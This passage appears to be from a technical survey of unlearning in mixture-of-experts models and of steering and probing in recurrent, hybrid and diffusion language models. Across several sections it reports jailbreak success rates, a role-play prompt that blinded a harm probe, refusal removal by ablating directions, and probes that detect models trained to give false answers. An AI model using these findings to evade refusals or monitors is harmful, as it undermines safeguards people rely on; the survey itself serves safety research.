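Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, applied all four methods to two MoE models and two dense ones. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion per token, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 16 billion and uses 2.4 billion. The dense models were Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The forget test was the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and each method got its own tuning on each model. Most of the MoE results combined a heavy loss on MMLU with modest forgetting, while the dense models did better on both. Zhuang and colleagues show the dense results only as points on a chart, but they give exact figures for the MoE models. For gradient ascent, they also varied which weights the training could change:

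| Weights trained | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP-Cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP-Cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.419 | 0.598 | 0.380 | 0.550 |
| Routers and experts | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.246 | 0.315 |
| Routers only | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.238 | 0.332 |
| Experts only | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.260 | 0.344 |

The Qwen result looks even worse after subtracting the 0.25 expected from guessing. Training routers and experts together removed 73% of the model's above-chance score on the hazardous questions and 74% of its above-chance score on everything else, so the damage was general and not at all selective. Training only the routers or only the experts didn't help.

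The other methods did little better on Qwen1.5-MoE. Gradient difference left MMLU at 0.297 despite its retain loss, and RMU left it at 0.356. NPO left it at 0.461 but produced less forgetting. NPO was also similar to gradient ascent, another of the four methods, because Zhuang and colleagues set its $\beta$ to 0.001, and NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

Two other groups have since found the same collapse. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.38 on MMLU after RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, and 0.35 on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which starts at about 0.70. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient ascent left Qwen1.5-MoE at 0.322 and NPO left it at 0.248, which is no better than guessing. The size of the damage varies with the set-up, but there is little doubt that it occurs on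 these models.

### How the loss can fall without forgetting

Suppose that a model's knowledge of some hacking technique sits mainly in two experts of one layer, and that the router sends questions about the technique to them. Training can raise the model's error on these questions by changing the two experts until they no longer hold the knowledge, or by lowering their router scores so that the router picks experts that never learned the technique. Either way, the model fails at the questions and the forget loss falls by the same amount.

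Changing the router is usually easier. A single matrix controls access to every expert in a layer, and Zhu and colleagues observed larger gradients for the router's weights than for the experts'. Zhuang and colleagues tracked which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite used for the forget set during gradient ascent. At the start, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens. During training, the overlap with this original selection and the forget loss both fell steadily.

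This expert selection shift causes two problems. The bypassed experts can keep knowledge that someone with access to the weights could recover. The training also alters the replacement experts, which support other abilities. Zhuang and colleagues regard this second problem as the main reason for the drop in MMLU scores.

Freezing the router keeps its weights constant, but its decisions can still change because they also depend on the representation $x_\ell$ from the layer below. In the earlier example, the router gives three experts scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and picks the top two. If training alters an expert one layer down, $x_\ell$ changes slightly, and the same router weights may now give 2.0, 0.95 and 1.05. The router then picks the third expert instead of the second.

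Zhu and colleagues measure such changes with routing stability. For each query $x$ in a set $Q$, they compare the experts selected before and after unlearning:

$$RS_\ell = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} \frac{|\mathcal{S}^{pre}_\ell(x) \cap \mathcal{S}^{post}_\ell(x)|}{|\mathcal{S}^{pre}_\ell(x) \cup \mathcal{S}^{post}_\ell(x)|} .$$

This is the Jaccard overlap, the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in at least one. If the router picks six experts each time and two stay the same, the selections contain 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 different experts, so the stability is 2/10 = 0.2. This is lower than the share of experts that stayed, a third.

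Qwen3-30B-A3B picks eight of 128 experts. Its stability on WMDP after ordinary unlearning was between 0.21 and 0.45, meaning roughly three to five of the eight experts stayed the same. Two random selections would score about 0.03. Freezing the router raised stability under RMU only from 0.43 to 0.57, and the MMLU score ended at 0.32, no better than without the freeze.

The queries in $Q$ come from the retain set, so routing stability directly measures how far ordinary questions get diverted, but not whether hazardous ones do.

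### SEUF: one expert and an anchor

The method that Zhuang and colleagues propose, SEUF, confines the training to a single expert and its router. It runs a sample of the forget set through the model, averages the weight that the router gives each expert, and picks the expert with the highest average in the whole model. It then adds an anchor loss,

$$L_{anchor} = \| g - a \|^2,$$

where $g$ holds the router's outputs for the layer and $a$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. The penalty grows when the router turns away from the chosen expert, so the training has to change that expert's contents.

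SEUF trains 0.06% of the parameters and can be added to any of the four methods. On Qwen1.5-MoE, adding it to gradient ascent raised the MMLU score from 0.339 to 0.501 with about the same forgetting, and adding it to RMU raised the score from 0.356 to 0.535.

It is less clear that the anchor contributes to these results. When Zhuang and colleagues removed it in a test with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU fell only from 0.549 to 0.544 and forgetting was just as complete. However, that test used a forget set about celebrities, on which gradient ascent already did little harm. The choice of expert matters on Qwen1.5-MoE, where applying RMU to a random expert produced much less forgetting than applying it to the one SEUF selects (0.351 against 0.254). On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a random expert gave slightly more forgetting than the selected one (0.272 against 0.286) and kept slightly less general ability. Much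 of SEUF's benefit may come from training very few weights.

### GRIP: hard limits on the router

Zhu and colleagues object that SEUF's penalty discourages the router from drifting but doesn't prevent it. They also argue that because a token passes through several experts in every layer, the knowledge is probably spread over many of them, so editing one expert leaves the knowledge in the others intact.

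Their own method, GRIP, lets the training change every expert and restricts only the updates to the router. GRIP requires that an update $u$ to an expert's row of the router matrix leave that expert's score unchanged on every retain input that used it. To enforce this, it collects those inputs, finds perpendicular unit vectors $U$ that span them, and removes the part of the update that lies in their span:

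$$\bar{u} = u - U U^\top u .$$

Suppose all the retain inputs for an expert point in the direction (1, 0) and training produces the update (0.3, 0.5). The projection changes the update to (0, 0.5), which has no effect on those inputs. An expert's score may rise on a retain input that did not use it, but not enough for the expert to be selected. In the example with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the third expert's score may rise by less than 0.1.

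A second version imposes no limits during training. After unlearning, it computes new router weights that restore the original scores on the retain set, given the representations that now reach each layer. The table shows both versions with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhu and colleagues trained each variant to about the same level of forgetting so that the variants could be compared on the other columns.

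| Change to RMU | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.0× |
| Frozen router | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.0× |
| Limits on forget queries only | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.31× |
| SEUF | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.89 | not given |
| GRIP during training | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| GRIP after training | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.21× |

Across all the methods and both benchmarks in the study, GRIP raised stability to at least 0.94.

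The last row is the best evidence that routing causes the loss of ability. This version trains the experts exactly as plain RMU does and then changes only the router, yet MMLU ends at 0.66 instead of 0.35. The experts must therefore have kept most of their general knowledge, and the model was sending ordinary questions to the wrong ones. That fits badly with the view of Zhuang and colleagues that damage to the replacement experts is the main problem. The third row also fits badly with their view. It holds the forget queries to their original experts, which should have prevented most of the loss if they were right, but MMLU rose only to 0.41.

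Routing doesn't explain every failure, because training with gradient difference damages the experts themselves. Zhu and colleagues also tested this method on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted news articles. The second version of GRIP restored stability to 1.00, but the model scored 9.4 on the knowledge it should have kept, compared with 44.6 for a dense model.

Zhu and colleagues tested their two objections to SEUF separately by trying all four combinations of a penalty or a hard limit with one expert or all experts. The hard limit raised stability from about 0.89 to 0.96, whether training could change one expert or all of them. With one expert, it raised MMLU only from 0.58 to 0.60, which may be noise in single runs. Training all the experts instead of one raised MMLU to 0.65 under the hard limit but lowered it to 0.47 under the penalty. In a recovery test, 3% of the removed answers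 came back with GRIP, which combines the hard limit with all experts, compared with 7% or 8% for the other three combinations. These results support both objections, though neither change alone did much to improve MMLU or prevent recovery.

### TRACE: more protection for exposed experts

Xie and colleagues locate the problem in the retain data. An expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. Under gradient difference, the gradient for expert $j$ is

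$$-p^f_j\, \bar{g}^f_j + \lambda\, p^r_j\, \bar{g}^r_j ,$$

where $p^f_j$ and $p^r_j$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, and $\bar{g}^f_j$ and $\bar{g}^r_j$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert handles 40% of the forget tokens and 2% of the retain tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the pressure to forget has a weight of 0.40 and the pressure to preserve has a weight of 0.02. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 would balance this expert, but one that handles 10% of each would then get weights of 0.10 and 2.0 and could hardly forget anything.

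Their method, TRACE, trains only the experts that the forget set uses unusually often, and leaves the routers alone. It gives extra weight to the retain tokens that pass through those experts, until the weighted share is close to $p^f_j$. Xie and colleagues removed both biological and cybersecurity knowledge, so the WMDP figures here are averages of the two:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
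|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.539 | 0.595 | 0.490 | 0.567 |
| Gradient difference | 0.256 | 0.230 | 0.313 | 0.372 |
| SEUF | 0.261 | 0.492 | 0.283 | 0.455 |
| TRACE without extra weights | 0.266 | 0.573 | 0.249 | 0.534 |
| TRACE | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.264 | 0.554 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing which experts to train. The extra weights, which are the new idea, add only 0.009 and 0.021. They help more on a test with the Harry Potter books, where they raised the score for retained knowledge from 55 to 66. But the unedited model scored 62, so part of that gain is new learning from the retain set.

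TRACE selects many experts, but Zhuang and colleagues found that training one worked best. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU was 0.510 after they trained one expert, 0.465 after six in the same layer and 0.285 after three in different layers. However, they used gradient ascent, which has no retain loss, so each additional expert they trained was also unprotected. The number of experts that training can safely change probably depends on how well the retain data protect them.

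Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues compared GRIP with TRACE directly, but both groups ran SEUF themselves and found it weaker than their own method.

### Is the mixture-of-experts design the cause?

The strongest counterexample predates all three redesigns: Li and colleagues released a version of Mixtral 8x7B, an MoE model with 45 billion parameters, to which they had applied RMU. According to the Center for AI Safety's model card for *Mixtral 8x7B Instruct RMU*, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 34.0% on the biology questions and from 52.0% to 30.8% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU fell only from 68.2% to 67.1%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar MMLU loss for a dense model, Zephyr-7B, which fell from 58.5% to 56.9% after RMU.

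Zhuang and colleagues set the Mixtral result aside as a single method with ad-hoc adjustments. This is partly fair, since Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed to unlearn with RMU's published MoE settings, and they had to choose other layers and a different strength. But they didn't repeat the Mixtral experiment, and they left out full unlearning of that model because it required too much compute. SEUF with gradient ascent lowered the same Mixtral model's MMLU score from 0.689 to 0.636. RMU caused a smaller loss without any special treatment of the router, although SEUF lowered the score on the cybersecurity questions further, to 0.261.

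So a router alone is not enough to make unlearning fail. The number of experts might also matter. Mixtral picks two of eight experts in each layer, which allows 28 combinations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite picks six of 64, which allows about 75 million. A small change in router scores therefore has many more ways to change which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite picks. This is a guess, because none of the three MoE studies varies only the number of experts. If it is right, the problem should be worse in current models such as Kimi K3, which picks 16 of 896 and is far larger than any model in these tests.

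Results also depend on the subject to be forgotten. Zhuang and colleagues removed knowledge of 100 celebrities from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all succeeded without modification, and MMLU stayed between 92% and 97% of its original value. In the same task on Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU reduced MMLU to 0.242.

The choice of retain set also affects the results. Xie and colleagues used WikiText, general text from Wikipedia, in their main WMDP tests. When they replaced it with harmless text about biology and cybersecurity, plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE on both models. The new text passes through many of the same experts as the forget set, so training on it protects those experts. This suggests that an engineer could adapt gradient difference to these models by changing only the retain set. Li and colleagues found the opposite for dense models in the first version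 of their paper, where a predecessor of RMU worked better with WikiText than with text on related subjects. The two groups used different methods, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a sensible default for dense models can be a poor one for MoE models.

The original comparison can't settle the question, because its four models differ in much more than routing. Four developers trained them on different data. The dense models use between about four and eight billion parameters per token, and the MoE models use fewer than three billion. Qwen1.5-MoE was built from a dense model, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite was an MoE model from the start. None of the three MoE studies tested a matched pair of dense and MoE models.

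Zhu and colleagues use a dense reference score of 0.70 on MMLU, which they attribute to Zephyr-7B with RMU, but Li and colleagues measured only 58.5% for Zephyr-7B before any unlearning. A different prompt style could explain a few points of that gap, but hardly all of it. It is safer to compare a model unlearned with GRIP to the same model before unlearning. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about 0.70 before unlearning and 0.65 or 0.66 after unlearning with GRIP. In a separate test without worked examples in the prompt, models kept 86% to 90% of their MMLU score with GRIP and about 66% without it.

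### Unlearning in dense models

Unlearning often works badly on dense models, and a method can't be expected to work better after it is moved to another architecture. Li and colleagues tested three older methods on Zephyr-7B in the first version of their paper. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, reduced the MMLU score from 58.5% to 45.2% but reduced the biology score only from 65.5% to 59.5%. SSD reduced the MMLU score to 41.5%. Zhuang and colleagues found heavy damage with little forgetting in MoE models, and these results show that the same pattern can occur without a router.

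RMU does not transfer reliably between dense models either. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three of RMU's five WMDP accuracies on Zephyr-7B were 0.35 or lower, while all five on Qwen3-32B, which is also dense, were above 0.6. Some of that gap may come from settings that suited the smaller model.

A model may retain knowledge even when its scores fall. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that RMU reduced a dense model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.5% to 28.0%, but accuracy returned to 61.2% in one recovery test. Unlearning can therefore hide knowledge instead of removing it in dense models as well as in MoE models, where routing adds another way to hide it.

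Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests teach the model the answers. When they applied one to a small Llama model that had not undergone unlearning, its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They also found that results depend on task format, so a method can look weak on multiple-choice questions but strong when the model has to write its answer. They conclude that current tests may overstate or understate the success of unlearning.

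The same doubts apply to recovery rates in MoE models, including the 3% for GRIP. Zhu and colleagues compared architectures in one test, which changed only the prompts. The changed prompts raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 11.5 percentage points after ordinary unlearning on an MoE model, by 4.5 points with GRIP and by 2.5 points on a dense model. This suggests that routing makes unlearning even shallower, but the dense and MoE models were again not a matched pair.

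## Tests of steering and probing on recurrent language models

Unlearning retrains the weights, which in an MoE model can make the router choose the wrong experts. Steering changes only activations, so it should depend less on how the layers are built. Recurrent models are a good test of this because they replace attention with recurrence.

Contrastive activation addition, the standard form of steering, adds a multiple of the difference in mean activations to the residual stream. Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream, so the same method runs on them once an engineer has found the right layers in the code, though the vector may not change their behaviour.

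### Mamba against a transformer

Paulo and colleagues tested steering and probing on recurrent language models in 2024. Their best-controlled comparison used the matched pair described earlier, Mamba 2.8b and the transformer BTLM-3b, both pretrained on SlimPajama.

The researchers studied seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each test question has two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. In one question, for example, the model is told that its developers want it to use more slang and is asked for its consent. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged activations at the answer letter over pairs of prompts that differ only in that letter.

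Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed. Sycophancy and refusal also changed less in RWKV-v5 than in Llama 2, a larger and less closely matched pair. But RWKV-v5 responded more steadily than Llama 2, where a larger multiplier sometimes reversed the effect.

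The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is weak evidence that Mamba resists steering. Paulo and colleagues report only the best layer for each multiplier, which inflates the figures for both models. They also didn't rescale the vectors, so a multiplier of 2 isn't equally strong in both. The weak effect on refusal matters more for safety, but recurrence can't explain it because BTLM shows it too.

### Steering the recurrent state

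A Mamba layer updates its fixed-size state $s_t$ at each token:

$$s_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from the current token and $A$ is a fixed matrix, while $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input. The step size $\Delta_t$ sets how strongly the current token contributes to the state.

Paulo and colleagues used a method they called state steering, which adds a difference in mean states to the state itself. It has no exact counterpart in a transformer, which stores keys and values for every earlier token and has no single fixed-size summary to average. To steer a whole reply, they added the state vector once, at the last token before the reply, and the recurrence carried it forward, whereas an ordinary steering vector must be added at every token. With a state vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV-v5 responded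 in French to an English request for a story about dogs. Such stories are hand-picked examples, and the researchers reported no success rate for them.

On the multiple-choice questions, steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering already changes the state, because the steered activations feed into $x_t$. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because in a linear system the two effects would add up even if both interventions changed the same thing. The model must also respond less to each additional intervention, but the experiments don't show where in the model this happens.

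A later method for Mamba multiplies activations instead of adding a vector. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for a layer that seems to restrict the flow of information, and scale up the activations there that vary most with the state updates. Their paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, reports an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, none of which measures a safety behaviour.

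The evidence for the method is also mixed. In a comparison of possible targets on IFEval, a test of instruction following, steering the chosen layer and activations gave 72.5%, the same score as the unsteered model, while other choices gave between 33.5% and 69%. This shows that scaling the wrong activations does harm, but it doesn't show any benefit from the method. The procedure also marks 668 of 768 subspaces as sensitive, which is broad for a "bottleneck". And the unsteered Mamba, with 130 million parameters, scores 100% on LongBench v2, a hard test of long documents, which Mohan and colleagues cut to 256 tokens, so scores like that are little evidence of the model's ability.

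### Reading predictions and hidden answers

Probing reads activations without changing them. The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the model's final decoding step to it, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first applies a linear correction, trained separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

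Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction. Paulo and colleagues trained such lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3b. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

Mamba's early layers did worse than those of the other models and mostly decoded to the most recent input token, probably because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. RWKV-v4 is also recurrent, but it has separate matrices and didn't show this problem.

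In a harder test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe succeeds if it recovers the correct answer while the model gives a false one. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one (random guessing scores 0.5).

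| Probe | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CCS (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The paper's summary lists 0.52 for BTLM in the third row, but BTLM's eleven task results average 0.71, so the 0.52 is probably an error. Without that figure, Mamba's lead is small throughout.

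The averages also don't show the complete failures on modular arithmetic and squaring, where the probes averaged about 0.50 in both models. Mamba scored only 0.59 on hard modular arithmetic with Alice in the prompt, so there may have been little knowledge to find. That doesn't explain the failure on squaring, where Mamba scored 0.77. CCS, which looks for answers that are consistent under negation, fell to 0.54 in both models when the researchers trained it on prompts with Alice and Bob mixed.

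On one task, results were consistently worse for the recurrent model, Mamba. A detector that flags activations unlike those from easy Alice prompts scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

### Refusal in newer recurrent and hybrid models

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) retested refusal, which steering had hardly changed in 2024. They computed new steering vectors on Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6, Zamba2 (a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers) and two transformers.

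They changed one step of the procedure, averaging only the layer's new output, $F_\ell(h_\ell)$, rather than the residual stream to which the model adds it. If a linear probe classifies the prompt as harmful, the system adds the refusal vector throughout the reply. The table shows how often a jailbreak that dictates the start of the reply still succeeded.

| Model | Layers that supplied the vector | No steering | Steering |
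|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mamba | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Time mixing | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 7B | Attention | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2 7B | Mamba | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Attention | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention | 25.0% | 0.0% |

RWKV-6 responded least, and its row rests on only 40 prompts.

In a control experiment, the researchers varied where they measured the vector independently of where they added it. On Falcon-Mamba, a vector measured at the layer output reduced the jailbreak's success rate to 6%, whether they added it there or to the residual stream. A vector of the same size measured in the residual stream left the rate at 100%. The 100% overstates the harm, because the replies degenerated into repetitive text that the automatic judge scored as compliance. Mistral, a transformer, showed the same pattern less sharply, with rates of 15%, 23%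 and 48% respectively. Where the vector is measured matters in transformers too, so recurrence isn't the cause.

This may partly explain why Paulo and colleagues, who measured in the residual stream, saw so little effect on refusal. But their models were trained differently and were tested on choices between two letters, so the results are only loosely comparable.

The steering adds nothing to the probe as a defence. Bosco and Srinivasan found that returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires works equally well. With steering, a role-play attack still succeeded 30% of the time on Falcon-Mamba, down from 81.5%, and its success rate on Mistral did not fall.

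The probes failed differently in each model. A widely known role-play prompt stopped RWKV-6's probe from firing at all. The probe on Zamba2's Mamba layers fired on every harmless request in a jailbreak template, even after the researchers added such cases to its training. The steering vector for those layers worked, but the researchers had no usable way to trigger it.

Recurrent layers also provide new quantities to probe. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe on the step size $\Delta_t$ separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, close to the 0.99 for the layer's output. However, holding $\Delta_t$ constant didn't change refusals. The step size could therefore be used to monitor for harmful prompts but not to control refusal.

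In Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, removing the refusal direction had a large effect at the Mamba layers and an inconclusive one at the attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in the hybrids it examines, linear-attention layers build the query and ordinary attention layers look up the answer. This might explain such differences, but the paper does not test refusal.

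### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Routing interferes with steering much less than with unlearning. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, computed refusal vectors from the residual stream of GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. They used the vectors to suppress refusals, which worked on 65% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and its system prompt. Steering worked even though the vectors may have changed which experts the routers in later layers picked.

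A vector from a single expert achieved on average 78% of the full vector's effect when the researchers could choose any layer, and 54% when they had to use the same layer as the full vector. Some earlier work looks for "safety experts" by counting which experts the router picks more often for harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues found that these counts poorly predicted which experts would supply an effective vector. An engineer who ports steering to an MoE model is therefore better off using the whole residual stream than searching for the right expert.

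Their success also shows that a refusal vector does not always have to come from a layer's new output. Marbut and colleagues subtracted a vector to suppress refusal, while Bosco and Srinivasan added one to strengthen it. Where the vector is measured may matter mainly for strengthening refusal, where steering too strongly ruins the text.

Diffusion language models fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) computed refusal vectors for three of these models. In LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, the vectors that worked came from a few middle-to-late layers and a few token positions. Some of these positions come before the user's request. A vector from there would be useless in an ordinary language model, where early tokens carry no information about later ones, but in a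 diffusion model every token can draw on the whole prompt. In MMaDA, no layers or positions clearly stood out. MMaDA also refused much less often before any steering, so there was less refusal for the vector to control.

### Carrying an old vector or probe to a new model

Almost all the tests so far computed a fresh vector on each model, so they show that the procedure survives a change of architecture but not whether a vector from one model works on another. When Shnaidman and colleagues moved LLaDA's vector to Llama 3 8B, an ordinary transformer, it did not work reliably. They conclude that different architectures represent safety constraints differently. Bosco and Srinivasan point out that this test used no map between the two models' activations. Moving a vector between two separately trained transformers would probably fail too, because each has its own coordinates.

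A map can translate between those coordinates. Researchers run the same texts through models A and B, and fit a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ so that $h_B \approx M h_A + b$. A steering vector is a change in activations, so the offset cancels and the vector becomes

$$v_B = M v_A .$$

A probe needs a different rule because it is a set of weights for scoring activations. If $N$ is the matrix of the reverse map, from B to A, then $w_A^\top h_A \approx w_A^\top N h_B$ plus a constant, so

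$$w_B = N^\top w_A .$$

If the first of two coordinates is ten times larger in B and the second is the same, the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The two identical vectors end up almost at right angles.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used these rules to move probes and vectors among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on neutral text, without labels for truth or sentiment. The table gives each result as a share of what the receiving model's own probe or vector achieves. For probes, the share is based on how far AUROC exceeds 0.5.

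| From → to | Truth: probe | Truth: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept a larger share of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases, but the two percentages measure different things, and AUROC understates losses near its maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering vectors in nine cases. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text.

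Including Qwen makes this partly a test across architectures. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes Qwen3-Next and its successors as hybrids that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer. If the change of architecture hurt transfer, transfers to and from Qwen should do worse than those between Llama and Gemma. For steering, they did slightly better on average, with 60% against 53% for truth and 77% against 71% for sentiment. These results show no sign of a large loss from changing architecture, though three models are too few to rule out a small one.

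Sadeghi and Becker also found that, within each model, the direction that detected truthfulness best was a poor steering vector, with only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. A monitoring probe that still works on a new architecture therefore can't be assumed to steer the model as well.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested a larger change of architecture, from transformers to models without attention. They transferred refusal directions both ways between Llama and two Falcon-Mamba models, and between Mistral and one of those two. They also transferred Llama's direction to RWKV-6 and Zamba2. In the main comparison, they mapped one model to another using only a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. They also tested harm probes on categories of harm left out of training. Probes transferred from Llama or Mistral to Falcon-Mamba averaged 0.95, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probes.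 On the hardest category, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78.

Removing the carried direction from Falcon-Mamba also made the model answer requests it normally refuses, about as often as removing its own direction did. Removing a random direction made no difference. On RWKV-6, however, removing a random direction produced more than half of the effect, so the transfer there is much less convincing. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each had only one safety-tuned version to test.

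In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can turn any single direction into any other. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore go too far when they argue that a rotation can't create a match that isn't there, and conclude that the models share one representation of refusal. They also fitted their rotation on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so it was partly chosen to match the difference between the two kinds. The results on unseen categories are better evidence, and maps fitted on neutral text, like those of Sadeghi and Becker, would make a stricter test.

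Transferring a direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba can still help when there are few labelled prompts. Researchers can use the same prompts to fit either a map between the two models or a new direction from scratch. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from an unseen category, while the new one caught 62.8%. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labelled ones.

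Transfer losses between ordinary transformers provide a baseline for all these figures. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven dense models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The maps combine several layers of one model to predict each layer of the other, which worked better than matching single layers at the same relative depth. Hallucination probes transferred through these maps reached an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with about 0.60 for an earlier linear method. Maps to or from Gemma were the least accurate, although Gemma 2 is also a transformer. Poor transfer to a recurrent model would therefore not show that recurrence was the cause.

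Other experiments stay within one model family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moves steering vectors from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters to the one with eight billion, and between GPT-2 models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) moves them from smaller models to larger ones, including a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. *PRISM* (2026) moves them between a small tool-calling model and a larger one in the same family, using a map fitted only on harmless inputs.

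*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) studies models that also process images. It reports that emotion vectors from Ministral-3 had almost no similarity to those of other models until a map raised their cosine similarity to between 0.64 and 0.72. Steering then worked in both directions. The vectors of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 already corresponded without a map, and adding one didn't always help.

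### Transformers converted into recurrent models

Developers can also convert a trained transformer instead of training a recurrent model from scratch. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) replaces half or three quarters of the attention layers with Mamba layers initialized from the old attention weights, and trains the new model to imitate the original. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a two-stage method for a similar conversion.

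There seems to be no published test of whether refusals, or any other safety behaviour, survive such a conversion. *The Mamba in the Llama* evaluates its models on how well they predict text and on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. A converted model could do well on both yet comply with requests that the original model refused, if such requests were rare in the conversion data.

The effect of converting a model to MoE is no clearer, because the unlearning studies that used Qwen1.5-MoE didn't compare its safety behaviour with that of its dense parent.

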